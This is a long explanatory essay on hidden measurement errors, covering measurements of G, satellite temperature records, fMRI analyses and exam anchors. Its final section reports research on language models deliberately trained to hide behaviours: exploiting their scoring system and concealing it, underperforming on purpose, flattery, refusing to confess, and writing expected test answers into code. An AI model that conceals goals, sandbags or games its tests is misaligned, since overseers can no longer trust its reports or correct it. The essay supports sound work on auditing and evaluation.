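The ratio was about five in Rothleitner and Schlamminger's 2017 review, *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G*. Much of the improvement comes from JILA, whose team discovered that it had miscalculated two effects of the pendulum's rotation and changed its result from 6.67234 ± 0.00014 to the one in the table. With the original figures, the ratio for these 16 results would still be nearly five.

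When independent results scatter more than their stated uncertainties can explain, metrologists call the excess *dark uncertainty*. A laboratory cannot detect it from its own data alone. Since G has a single true value, at least some of the laboratories must have overlooked errors, and some of those errors have since been found. The Wuhan group published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999. It later raised the value to 6.6723, a change of more than three times the original uncertainty, after correcting for the air that its large masses displaced and for uneven density in the metal.

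### Multiplying the uncertainties or adding to them

One remedy is to multiply every stated uncertainty by the same factor. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, chooses a factor large enough to bring every score between −2 and 2. For these results, that factor is 3.9. Merkatas and colleagues object that this rule is too strict, because even if all 16 stated uncertainties were correct, there would be a 53% chance of at least one score falling outside that range.

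Multiplying doesn't change the relative weights, so the consensus remains 6.67429 and its uncertainty grows from 0.00004 to 0.00015. The alternative, which is usual in medical research, is a *random-effects model*:

xᵢ = G + λᵢ + εᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the error that the laboratory's stated uncertainty covers, and λᵢ is a further deviation peculiar to that experiment. The model treats the λᵢ as random draws with a standard deviation τ, which is the dark uncertainty. Each result then has a total uncertainty of √(uᵢ² + τ²). The most common way of fitting the model gives τ = 0.00056, and the two remedies treat individual laboratories very differently:

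| Result | Stated uncertainty | Multiplied by 3.9 | With τ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUST 2018 (first method) | 0.000078 | 0.00030 | 0.00057 |
| BIPM 2014 | 0.00016 | 0.00062 | 0.00058 |
| LENS 2014 | 0.00099 | 0.00386 | 0.00114 |

Multiplying all the uncertainties by a common factor leaves the HUST result with about 160 times the weight of the LENS one, so the LENS result hardly counts. Under the random-effects model, HUST has only four times the weight, because a very small stated uncertainty makes little difference if every experiment may have a hidden error several times larger. The consensus value falls to 6.67399 ± 0.00025, which is compatible with 6.67429. The choice of model therefore affects each laboratory's influence more than it affects the value of G.

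Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, compared the two models on measurements of G and found that the data favoured multiplication. But they also cite simulations in which the random-effects model gave reliable intervals even when multiplication was the correct description, whereas multiplication did badly when the random-effects model was correct. The random-effects model therefore seems the safer default for laboratories whose mistakes nobody has studied.

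Both remedies penalise laboratories whose results were fine. Merkatas and colleagues therefore let different groups of results have different amounts of dark uncertainty, which gives 6.67408 ± 0.00024. Results far from the consensus tend to be assigned more dark uncertainty, and so count for less. This is reasonable if most laboratories are roughly right, but if one laboratory had avoided a mistake that all the others made, its result would be given the least weight.

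### Three widths for one line

Dark uncertainty has practical consequences in chip manufacturing, where engineers measure lines only a few nanometres wide. An industry roadmap calls for an uncertainty of ±0.17 nm by 2028 and recommends getting there by combining different methods. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, tried this on an earlier comparison of lines about 13 nm wide. The ranges are 95% intervals:

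| Method | Width |
|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscope | 12.9 ± 0.3 nm |
| Scanning electron microscope | 13.4 ± 0.2 nm |
| X-ray scattering | 12.6 ± 0.3 nm |

A *common-mean model* assumes that all three methods measure the same width without bias. Its weighted average is about 13.1 ± 0.15 nm, which would appear to meet the roadmap's target. The random-effects model instead gives 13.0 ± 0.8 nm, with a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm. The common-mean model therefore understates the uncertainty by up to a factor of five, because it treats the methods' conflicting results as consistent.

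Dropping the scanning microscope would not have solved the problem. The other two methods are marginally consistent and together give about 12.75 ± 0.2 nm. An engineer with only those two results would have had no warning that a third method would give 13.4 nm.

Consistency is also hard to show with only a few results. Dixson and colleagues added extra variance to each of the three results until Cochran's test no longer detected a conflict. A quarter of the variance estimated with the random-effects model was enough. Passing the test with so few results is therefore weak evidence that dark uncertainty is absent, and the team advises engineers to assume inconsistency unless they have evidence against it. With only three methods, the dark uncertainty could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 nm.

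Part of the disagreement may come from how width is defined. A real line is often wider at the bottom than at the top, and X-ray scattering averages over a much larger area than a microscope images. Dixson and colleagues suggest changing things that should not matter, such as the tilt of the electron beam, and checking whether the corrected width stays the same. Regnault did something similar when he varied the glass of his thermometers.

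### Repeating the French experiment

A random-effects model estimates the size of the hidden errors but doesn't identify them. The physicist Stephan Schlamminger and his colleagues at NIST looked for them directly by repeating the BIPM experiment, which had the most discrepant result in the table. Schlamminger told The Debrief, in *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade, Another Surprise in the Quest*, that nobody had repeated a measurement of G before.

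The French result had seemed reliable. In 2001, BIPM measured G in two largely independent ways with the first version of the apparatus, and the answers agreed with each other but were well above the best earlier value, according to Physics Today's *Another close look at “big G”* (2013). A rebuilt version gave almost the same result in 2014, and BIPM sent it to NIST in 2016. Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the NIST team replaced the disk carrying the small masses and rewrote the control software.

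In the apparatus, four metal cylinders stand on a rotating carousel. Four smaller ones sit inside it on a disk that hangs from a metal strip about as thick as a human hair. In free mode, the team measured how far the disk turned as the outer masses attracted the inner ones. In servo mode, they applied a voltage that held the disk still and calculated the force from the voltage. They used copper masses first and then sapphire ones, in case the material affected the result.

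Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French value. Experimenters may stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they expect. He therefore asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. This technique, called *blinding*, shifted the calculated value of G by an unknown amount, so the team could study and correct the experiment without knowing whether a correction brought their result closer to the French value.

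According to NIST, Schlamminger was about to open the envelope in 2022 when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, and he put it off. He opened it during a conference talk in July 2024. The secret number had the sign he was hoping for, but it was too large for his result to match the French one. The team spent two more years on the analysis, no longer blinded.

*A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (Siegel, 2026) gives NIST's published value as 6.67387, with an uncertainty of 0.00038 (0.0057%). The abstract on NIST's website for *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 instead. The French value is 0.00167 higher than 6.67387, a difference of about four times the combined uncertainty of √(0.00038² + 0.00016²). The NIST result is compatible with CODATA's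 recommended 6.67430 ± 0.00015.

An error that affected both experiments equally can't explain the difference between their results, so the cause is probably something that changed between Sèvres and NIST's campus in Maryland, in the apparatus, the room or the analysis. The team discovered one new effect, a small twisting force that arises when a slight temperature difference acts on the gas left in the vacuum chamber. Schlamminger doesn't know how strong it was in France, because he has little information about the temperatures and pressure there, but he thinks it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

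NIST's results also disagree with each other. According to NIST, copper and sapphire gave "virtually identical results", but the four values that Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, takes from the journal article are less tidy:

| Masses | Servo mode | Free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.673642 ± 0.000155 | 6.674021 ± 0.000202 |
| Sapphire | 6.672637 ± 0.000250 | 6.673636 ± 0.000627 |

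In servo mode, copper and sapphire differ by 0.001, more than half the gap between NIST and BIPM. After allowing for the errors that the four values share, Kumar calculates a Birge ratio of 2.9 for this single apparatus. The NIST team recognised the problem and included the dark uncertainty between its own data sets in the final figure, so its uncertainty is larger than the one BIPM stated in 2014. Including it probably makes the stated uncertainty more realistic.

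Kumar also noticed that the free mode gave a larger twisting force than the servo mode by about the same amount, 1.9 trillionths of a newton-metre, whichever masses were in place. Sapphire is less than half as dense as copper, so its gravitational pull is weaker and a fixed error distorts its result more. An error of that size would separate the two modes by 61 parts per million for copper and 137 for sapphire, close to the observed gaps of 57 and 150. This suggests that a small constant force affects one of the modes, though it doesn't show which. Changing the distance between the masses would test this, because a constant force should distort G less when the gravitational pull is stronger.

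### Errors that every laboratory makes

Like triple collocation, a round-robin test can't detect an error common to all the participants. Such an error would shift the consensus value without changing Q, the Birge ratio or the dark uncertainty, so Dixson and colleagues treat dark uncertainty as a lower bound on the uncertainty the laboratories have missed.

Several laboratories made the same error in measuring G. Some experimenters calculate the stiffness of a torsion balance's fibre from how fast the balance swings, but a real fibre is slightly stiffer when it twists quickly than when it twists slowly. CODATA later corrected the 1982 value from what is now NIST and an early Wuhan value for this effect, and revised a 1997 value from Los Alamos because of uncertainty in the same correction. Comparing only experiments of this kind would not have exposed the error, because it pushes all their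 results in the same direction. Physicists had to study how fibres behave, or measure G in a way that doesn't depend on a fibre's stiffness.

Counting results also overstates how many independent measurements there are. The BIPM experiments of 2001 and 2014 and the NIST replication used successive versions of one apparatus, and in all three the free mode gave the higher value, although in 2001 the difference was well within the uncertainty. Kumar therefore left out the 2014 BIPM result when he used the older measurements to assess the NIST result. From the remaining 15, he estimated that laboratories understate their uncertainties by a factor of about three. NIST's four values are extremely improbable given the stated uncertainties, but multiplying all the uncertainties by that factor makes the values unremarkable (p = 0.38).

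How much a shared error matters depends on what people need the consensus for. A consensus kilogram that is slightly off does little harm to trade as long as every country uses it, but agreement on a wrong number doesn't help a physicist who wants to know how strongly masses attract each other.

### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Laboratories can also share data instead of objects. They then all start from identical readings, so any disagreement must come from the analysis. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 research teams the same functional MRI scans of 108 people. In the scanner, each person had accepted or refused a series of gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. The teams had to say yes or no to each of nine hypotheses about whether activity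 in a particular brain region varied with the size of the possible gains or losses.

No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way, and their answers varied widely:

| Hypotheses | Share of teams that reported an effect |
|---|---|
| One | 84% |
| Five | 21% to 37% |
| Three | 6% |

On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%. If a share p of the teams says yes, two teams picked at random will give different answers with a probability of about 2p(1 − p). This probability is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or 47%, for the most contested hypothesis, and averages about 30% over all nine. A reader who saw only one of these analyses in a journal would have had no sign of the disagreement.

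The teams agreed more closely before they converted their results to yes-or-no answers. Each team had also submitted a map of how strongly the signal in every voxel followed the gains or losses, and most of these maps were similar, even between teams that reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement therefore arose in the last steps, where a team chooses a threshold, a correction for multiple tests and the exact boundaries of a brain region. Teams with smoother images reported more effects, and the choice of software also mattered. An organiser who collects only the yes-or-no answers can't tell whether two teams had similar maps.

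None of this shows which teams were right, because nobody knows how these people's brains responded to the gambles. For each of the least popular hypotheses, the four teams that reported an effect may have made mistakes, or the other 66 may have used methods too insensitive to find it. To measure errors instead of disagreement, the organisers would have had to add an artificial effect of known size to the scans.

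The organisers also ran markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would report each effect. Traders expected far more positive findings than the teams reported, and those who had analysed the data themselves were overoptimistic too.

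## Detecting drift in an instrument that cannot be recalled

BIPM could send its apparatus to Maryland for other physicists to examine, but most satellites never come back. Engineers calibrate a satellite's instruments before launch, but the calibration slowly goes out of date. Launch vibration can shift the optics, ultraviolet light and contamination darken them, and detectors lose sensitivity. This slow change is called *drift*. It is a serious problem for anyone studying slow changes on Earth, because a camera that loses 1% of its sensitivity a year makes the planet seem to darken by 1% a year.

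### Looking at things that should not change

The usual practice, according to NASA, is to track how the pre-launch calibration changes by looking repeatedly at something stable. When the target is outside the spacecraft, engineers call this *vicarious calibration*. The table gives rough uncertainties for instruments that measure reflected sunlight:

| Reference | What has to be stable or known | Typical uncertainty |
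|---|---|---|
| White panel on board, lit by the Sun | The panel's reflectance | About 2% |
| Desert sites, such as parts of the Sahara | The brightness of the sand | About 3%, or 1–2% for changes over time |
| The Moon | The lunar surface | 5–10%, or about 0.1% for changes over time |
| Instrumented ground sites (RadCalNet) | The ground instruments and the model of the atmosphere | 3–5% |
| Simultaneous views by two satellites | The other satellite | 1–2%, plus the other satellite's own error |

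The Moon is excellent for detecting drift because its surface hardly changes. But nobody has measured its brightness very accurately, so it is a poor check on whether an instrument was right in the first place. RadCalNet, a network that began with sites in France, Namibia, China and the United States, uses automatic instruments to measure the ground's reflectance and the state of the air. Software then calculates what a satellite overhead should measure.

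Each reference can also drift. Sunlight darkens the white panel, for instance, so a weaker signal from it could mean that either the panel or the detector has changed. Suppose the signal from the panel has fallen by 8% since launch and the signal from the Moon by 5%. If the Moon is stable, the detector has lost 5% of its sensitivity and the panel has lost about 3% of its reflectance (0.92 / 0.95 = 0.97). If desert sites also look 5% darker, this explanation is much more convincing, since the Moon and the deserts have no common reason to darken.

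### A temperature record from nine satellites

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have measured the microwaves that oxygen in the air emits, which become stronger as the air warms. During every scan the instrument also looks at a warm plate fitted with thermometers and at cold, empty space. These serve as the two fixed points of its scale:

temperature = T_cold + (T_warm − T_cold) × (signal − cold signal) / (warm signal − cold signal).

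This is the early thermometer makers' method, and it also assumes that the response between the two points is a straight line. Christy, Spencer and Braswell (2000), in *MSU Tropospheric Temperatures*, report that the readings also depended on the instrument's own temperature, which rose as a satellite's orbit shifted and exposed it to more sunlight. According to Mears and Wentz (2017), in *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset*, this is probably because the electronics do not respond quite linearly.

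An error of a tenth of a degree hardly matters in a weather forecast, but it is serious when the trend being measured is a tenth of a degree per decade. John Christy and Roy Spencer built the UAH temperature record (named after the University of Alabama in Huntsville) by joining data from nine satellites into one series, comparing successive satellites while both were in orbit. Hurrell and Trenberth (1998), in *Difficulties in Obtaining Reliable Temperature Trends*, presented evidence that the changes from one satellite to the next had made the record's 1979–95 trend unreliable.

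### Falling satellites

The instrument scans from side to side. Its slanted outer views pass through more air than its inner ones, so the microwaves it receives there come from slightly higher up. UAH combined the two to estimate the temperature of the lowest few kilometres:

lower-air temperature = 4 × inner − 3 × outer.

The large multipliers also magnify errors. If the inner and outer readings have independent errors of 0.01 °C each, the result has an error of √(4² + 3²) × 0.01, or 0.05 °C.

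From 1979 to 1995 this estimate fell by 0.05 °C per decade, while surface thermometers showed a warming of 0.13. Both trends could have been right, because the air several kilometres up need not warm as fast as the ground. But in the tropics, the inner views showed a warming of 0.05 °C per decade and the outer views 0.10, and the formula combined these into a cooling of 0.11. For that to be correct, the lower air must have cooled while the surface below it and the layer above it both warmed. Weather balloons showed no such contrast between the layers.

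Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of the California company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS) found the cause, and shared it with Christy's team before publishing it in 1998. The thin air at 850 km slows the satellites, which had sunk by about 20 km over the 17 years. From lower down, the outer views meet the Earth less obliquely and so pass through less air, which makes them pick up lower, warmer air. Wentz and Schabel calculated a false warming of 0.008 °C per decade in the inner views and 0.052 in the outer ones. The error in the result is then

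4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 = −0.12 °C per decade.

Removing the false cooling caused by the satellites' sinking changed the temperature trend from −0.05 to +0.07. The diagnosis was convincing because it also explained the timing. The false cooling was concentrated in 1979–83 and 1989–92, when an active Sun had swollen the upper atmosphere and the satellites were sinking fastest.

Christy and colleagues accepted the correction, but they had meanwhile found errors in the opposite direction, caused by the instrument's temperature and the time of observation. Their trend for 1979–98 therefore rose only from +0.03 to +0.06, although correcting for the loss of height alone would have added almost 0.10.

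### The wrong time of day

The satellites also drifted sideways. NOAA-11 crossed the equator at about 2 p.m. local time when it was new and at about 6 p.m. six years later. Readings taken later and later in the day include part of the daily cycle of warming and cooling, and fitting a straight line to them will make that look like climate change.

To remove this effect, Christy and colleagues compared the two edges of each scan, where local time differs by about 80 minutes at the equator. Both readings come from the same instrument within seconds, which is an advantage. But if the satellite is tilted even slightly, the instrument views one edge through more air than the other, and the resulting difference looks like the effect of a change in the time of day.

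In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz, both of RSS, discovered that UAH's correction was wrong. According to SCNAT's *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, it had the wrong sign. UAH soon issued a new version. Its notice, quoted in Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements* (2005), gives a trend of +0.123 °C per decade, up by 0.035, and points out that the error was within the published margin of ±0.05. The error from the loss of height, however, had been more than twice that margin.

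The physics of the tropics had also suggested that something was wrong. When the surface there warms, rising moist air releases more heat as its vapour condenses, so the air above should warm more than the surface. Gavin (2005), a climate scientist who worked on one of the studies, explains in the blog post *Et Tu LT?* that satellites and climate models both showed this pattern from month to month. Over decades, UAH's uncorrected record departed from the pattern, while RSS's did not. Drift barely affects monthly changes, so the monthly agreement supported the physics independently of the disputed trends. Choosing a temperature record because it agrees with climate models and then using it to test those models would be circular. In this case, though, there was an identifiable mistake, which UAH acknowledged.

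Before 2005, UAH's defenders could point out that its satellite temperature trend closely matched the trend from weather balloons. Gavin thinks the match was probably luck. Most of the balloons in the comparison were far from the tropics, where the satellite error was largest, and daytime balloon readings turned out to have a bias that hid some of the warming.

RSS later had to make a large correction too. It had taken the daily temperature cycle from a climate model, and the trend depended heavily on which model it used. With three different models, Mears and Wentz obtained trends over land of 0.09, 0.32 and 0.33 °C per decade for 1979–2016. They then adjusted each model's daily cycle until satellites passing over at different times of day agreed as closely as possible, after which all three models gave trends of 0.21 or 0.22 °C per decade.

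| Record and period | Trend before (°C per decade) | Trend after | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAH, 1979–95 | −0.05 | +0.07 | Loss of height (RSS's calculation) |
| UAH, 1979–98 | +0.03 | +0.06 | Loss of height, time of observation, instrument temperature |
| UAH, 1978–2005 | +0.09 | +0.12 | Time of observation |
| RSS, 1979–2016 | +0.13 | +0.17 | Mainly time of observation |

The two teams still disagree about the rate of warming, with UAH's current version showing less than RSS's over the same years. Spencer (2026) gives UAH's trend up to May 2026 as +0.16 °C per decade. Mears and Wentz compared both records with one set of balloon data, using only the places the balloons covered, and found warming of 0.24 °C per decade in RSS's record, 0.15 in UAH's and 0.19 in the balloon data. They do not treat the balloons as ground truth, because the long-term errors of balloons are probably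 at least as large as those of satellites.

Some newer satellites use thrusters to keep their time of observation fixed. NOAA, the US weather agency, used these as a reference and worked backwards, correcting each older satellite's data to match. Its trend for the middle of the troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere) was close to UAH's and well below RSS's, so the corrections haven't all favoured one side.

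Competition between teams found errors that neither team's internal checks had caught, but it can miss errors the teams share. RSS and UAH process the data differently but use mostly the same satellites. Mears and Wentz compared two versions of each team's record with four sets of balloon data. For unknown reasons, all four satellite records warmed relative to the balloons in the early to mid-1990s and cooled relative to them from 1999 to about 2006.

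### Putting a standard in orbit

Errors accumulate when researchers join satellite records in a chain. If each overlap measures the offset between two neighbours with an independent uncertainty u, the offset between the first and last of n + 1 satellites has an uncertainty of √n × u. With nine satellites and 0.02 °C per overlap, that is √8 × 0.02, or about 0.06 °C. If one satellite fails before its successor is launched, the two never overlap, and their offset cannot be measured this way. A sufficiently accurate instrument in orbit would avoid both problems, because researchers could compare each satellite with it directly.

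NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* describes an attempt to show that this is possible for reflected sunlight. The instrument was launched on 15 May 2026 and installed on the outside of the International Space Station a week later. It measures both the Earth and the Sun with the same detector. Since

Earth signal / Sun signal = (sensitivity × sunlight × reflectance) / (sensitivity × sunlight),

the sensitivity cancels, and so does any drift in it. But the Sun is so much brighter than the Earth that the instrument has to dim it by a known factor, and that factor must now stay known. NASA gives a standard uncertainty of 0.3–0.6%, traceable to the international units. In July 2026 NASA announced the first measurements, taken over western Canada, and said that tests would continue for several months. The mission is a demonstration, and the original plan in the *CLARREO Pathfinder Report* was for just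 one year of operation, starting around 2020.

The European counterpart, TRUTHS, is not going ahead. The European Space Agency (ESA)'s *A benchmark for climate data* (2021) describes it as a "standards laboratory in space". It would have carried a cryogenic radiometer, which measures the power of light by finding the electrical power that heats a very cold detector by the same amount. The United Kingdom withdrew its funding at the end of 2025, and Spatial Source's *UK commits an extra £120m for Earth observation* (2025) reports that the money went to other ESA programmes. ESA calls the mission suspended, while *Satellite*, an entry in the UN weather agency (WMO)'s database, lists it as cancelled.

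Neither mission would have settled the argument between UAH and RSS, because both were designed for sunlight and the temperature record depends on microwaves.

### Exam questions that stay the same

Examiners have to replace their instrument regularly because pupils share the questions. If average marks fall from one year to the next, either the pupils are weaker or the new paper is harder. To tell which, examiners repeat some questions, known as *anchor items*.

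Suppose two 100-mark papers share 20 one-mark questions, called anchors. The first year's pupils average 60 on the whole paper and 12.0 on the anchors, and the second year's average 57 and 12.6. If the anchors are representative of the whole paper, the second group's extra 0.6 anchor marks correspond to 3 marks out of 100, so this group would have scored about 63 on the old paper. The new paper is therefore 6 marks harder, and the examiners add 6 to every score on it.

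Suppose one anchor question had leaked, and the share of pupils answering it correctly rose from 50% to 80%. That question alone would account for 0.3 of the 0.6-mark gain on the anchors. Examiners could spot it because the share answering correctly rose by less than two percentage points on average for the other 19. Without it, the estimated improvement falls from 3 marks to 1.6. But if teachers had drilled pupils equally on all 20 anchors, none would stand out, and the examiners would mistake the effect of the drilling for greater ability.

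Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare groups. A test of *measurement invariance* asks whether people with the same level of a trait get the same scores whichever group they belong to. The usual model is

average answer to question i = τᵢ + λᵢ × average level of the trait,

where λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait and τᵢ is the average answer when the trait is at zero. Psychologists first check that the same questions belong together in both groups, then that the λs are equal, and then that the τs are. If women cry more readily than equally depressed men, a question about crying has a higher τ for women, and including it makes women look more depressed than they are. The same doubt arises when researchers reuse a tool on a new version of an AI model.

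Psychologists can't test whether a questionnaire works the same way in two groups without assuming that some part of it does. If bias raised one group's answers to every question in proportion to how strongly each question reflects the trait, the results would look exactly as though that group had a higher average level of the trait. Psychologists therefore have to treat at least one question as unbiased, and they usually trust whichever questions agree with the majority. If seven out of ten questions have shifted together, the three that haven't will look biased.

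Researchers can sometimes test by experiment whether a change in scores came from the instrument. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of American 9- and 17-year-olds in a national survey fell implausibly far. Many of the questions were unchanged, but the organisers had altered the booklets they appeared in, including the order and timing. In 1988 they gave the old booklets to one random group of pupils and the new ones to another. Random groups should read equally well on average, so any difference in scores had to come from the booklets. That difference accounted for much of the earlier drop.

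## Language models with planted behaviours as test objects

Researchers can record every number an AI model computes, while neuroscientists can record only a small part of what happens in a living brain. But the AI researchers have no independent way to check what the numbers mean.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. The model converts the result into a score for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*, and the fixed numbers set by training are its *weights*. An *interpretability tool* is a method for working out what the model represents or does from its activations or weights.

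| Tool | What the researcher does | What a reading is supposed to show |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Fits a simple formula that predicts a label from the activations | Whether the activations contain certain information, such as whether a statement is true |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns out of thousands | Which concepts are active |
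| Logit lens | Applies the model's last step to the activations of an earlier layer | Which words the model would favour if it stopped there |
| Steering | Adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model writes | What behaviour those numbers cause |
| Activation oracle | Trains another language model to answer questions about activations | Whatever the question asks |

A probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researcher fits the coefficients to labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information.

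A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations as

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any one token. Somebody, often another language model, then names each pattern after the texts in which it is strongest. The name can be wrong even if the sum is accurate.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples. From activations alone, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions that the original model had received, classify texts, and predict the words just before or after a passage. To feed in an activation v, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation h at the same scale:

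new h = h + |h| × v/|v|,

where |h| is the length of h. They then tried the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever stating it. The oracle named the right word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best of the other interpretability tools.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason, by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that, as anyone who had read the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion and say it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Their improved oracle scored 0.435 on their own benchmark, where chance is 0, compared with 0.244 for the original recipe, but the improved oracle still often invented details. They also found that some poor results came from the choice of threshold. On one test for sycophancy (telling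 users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only half the time, because such oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. But when they compared a sycophantic case with an honest one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher score for the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

### A claim without an agreed test

A secret word makes a good test because the trainer chose it and so knows the correct answer. Other claims about AI models are harder to check. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply to AI the distinction psychologists make between a criterion and a construct. For example, a model's accuracy on a set of algebra questions is a criterion, whereas an intention to deceive is a construct, like anxiety.

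In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector for it requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples.

One difficulty is telling whether a model misleads someone as a strategy or as a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice does mislead Alice, but it may do so only out of learned habit, like a dog that misleads its owner by whining at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent believes, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards. Experimenters can look for this difference by changing what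 the listener believes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, but every example requires careful work.

Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret-service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and included stage directions describing its posture. The test counts this as dishonest, although an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. Instructions may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, it was mistaken when it said so, not lying.

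Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to deceive is good evidence of deception. But a detector tested only on such cases might just be recognising written plans. If researchers instead train a model to deceive, they know which behaviour they trained but not which belief or motive produces it. The test models described below supply ground truth about programs and behaviours, so passing a test on them is evidence only about those.

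### Networks built from a known program

The most artificial test models are the ones whose workings are known best. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One program calculates what share of the letters so far are x. For "xacx" it should give 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has four layers, two of which do nothing. One of the others marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and the next layer averages these marks over the letters so far.

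A tool that traces the calculation should pick out the two working layers and not the idle ones. A probe for the letter x would succeed even before the calculation starts, because the input numbers already identify each letter. Its result would be correct about what the activations contain but would not show how the network gets its answer.

Tracr gives every variable in a compiled network its own place in the activations, whereas trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues produced some overlap in compiled networks by training a compression of the activations while keeping the program's steps the same. The compression removed unnecessary features and made less important ones overlap.

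*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small networks whose weights were learned through training. The training pushes each network's internal steps to match those of a known program and stops other parts of the network from affecting the output. The paper used these networks to compare methods for finding *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a task. ACDC was substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing and statistically indistinguishable from a gradient-based method.

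Each of these networks performs one simple task, while a language model performs many. *InterpBench* defends this simplicity by arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit here won't be reliable on the largest language models. If so, only a failure is informative. But the argument assumes that the test network is easier to interpret in every way that matters to the method.

### Models that hide something

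A *model organism* is an AI model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. In a 2025 auditing game organised by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The organisers had trained it to exploit the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were among the tools. In another game that year, questioning alone was not enough to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

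Three successes out of four is an encouraging but imprecise result, since a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99% could plausibly produce it. The same teams can't repeat the game to narrow that range because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator. Using Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and opposition to regulating AI. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made 56 models in total. The investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It had 16 attempts per model with each tool, and made ten guesses at the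 end of each attempt.

| Extra tool | Attempts in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Investigator fixes the first words of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Honesty steering made results worse because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models given the stricter training.

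These figures measure the tool and the investigator together. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The score also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so it can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

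### When the model's own explanation is enough

A tool may also seem to work because the investigator could have learned the answer by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input has ten fields (colour, price and so on), and the decision depends on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give explanations that name the wrong fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

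An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one extra source of information, and had to predict 90 others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with an uncertainty of about two points:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
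| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Gradients and relevance patching were the only interpretability methods that reliably helped, and they helped modestly. Gradients measure how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if the numbers representing a field changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related calculation. When the explanation was true, reading it worked better than any interpretability method.

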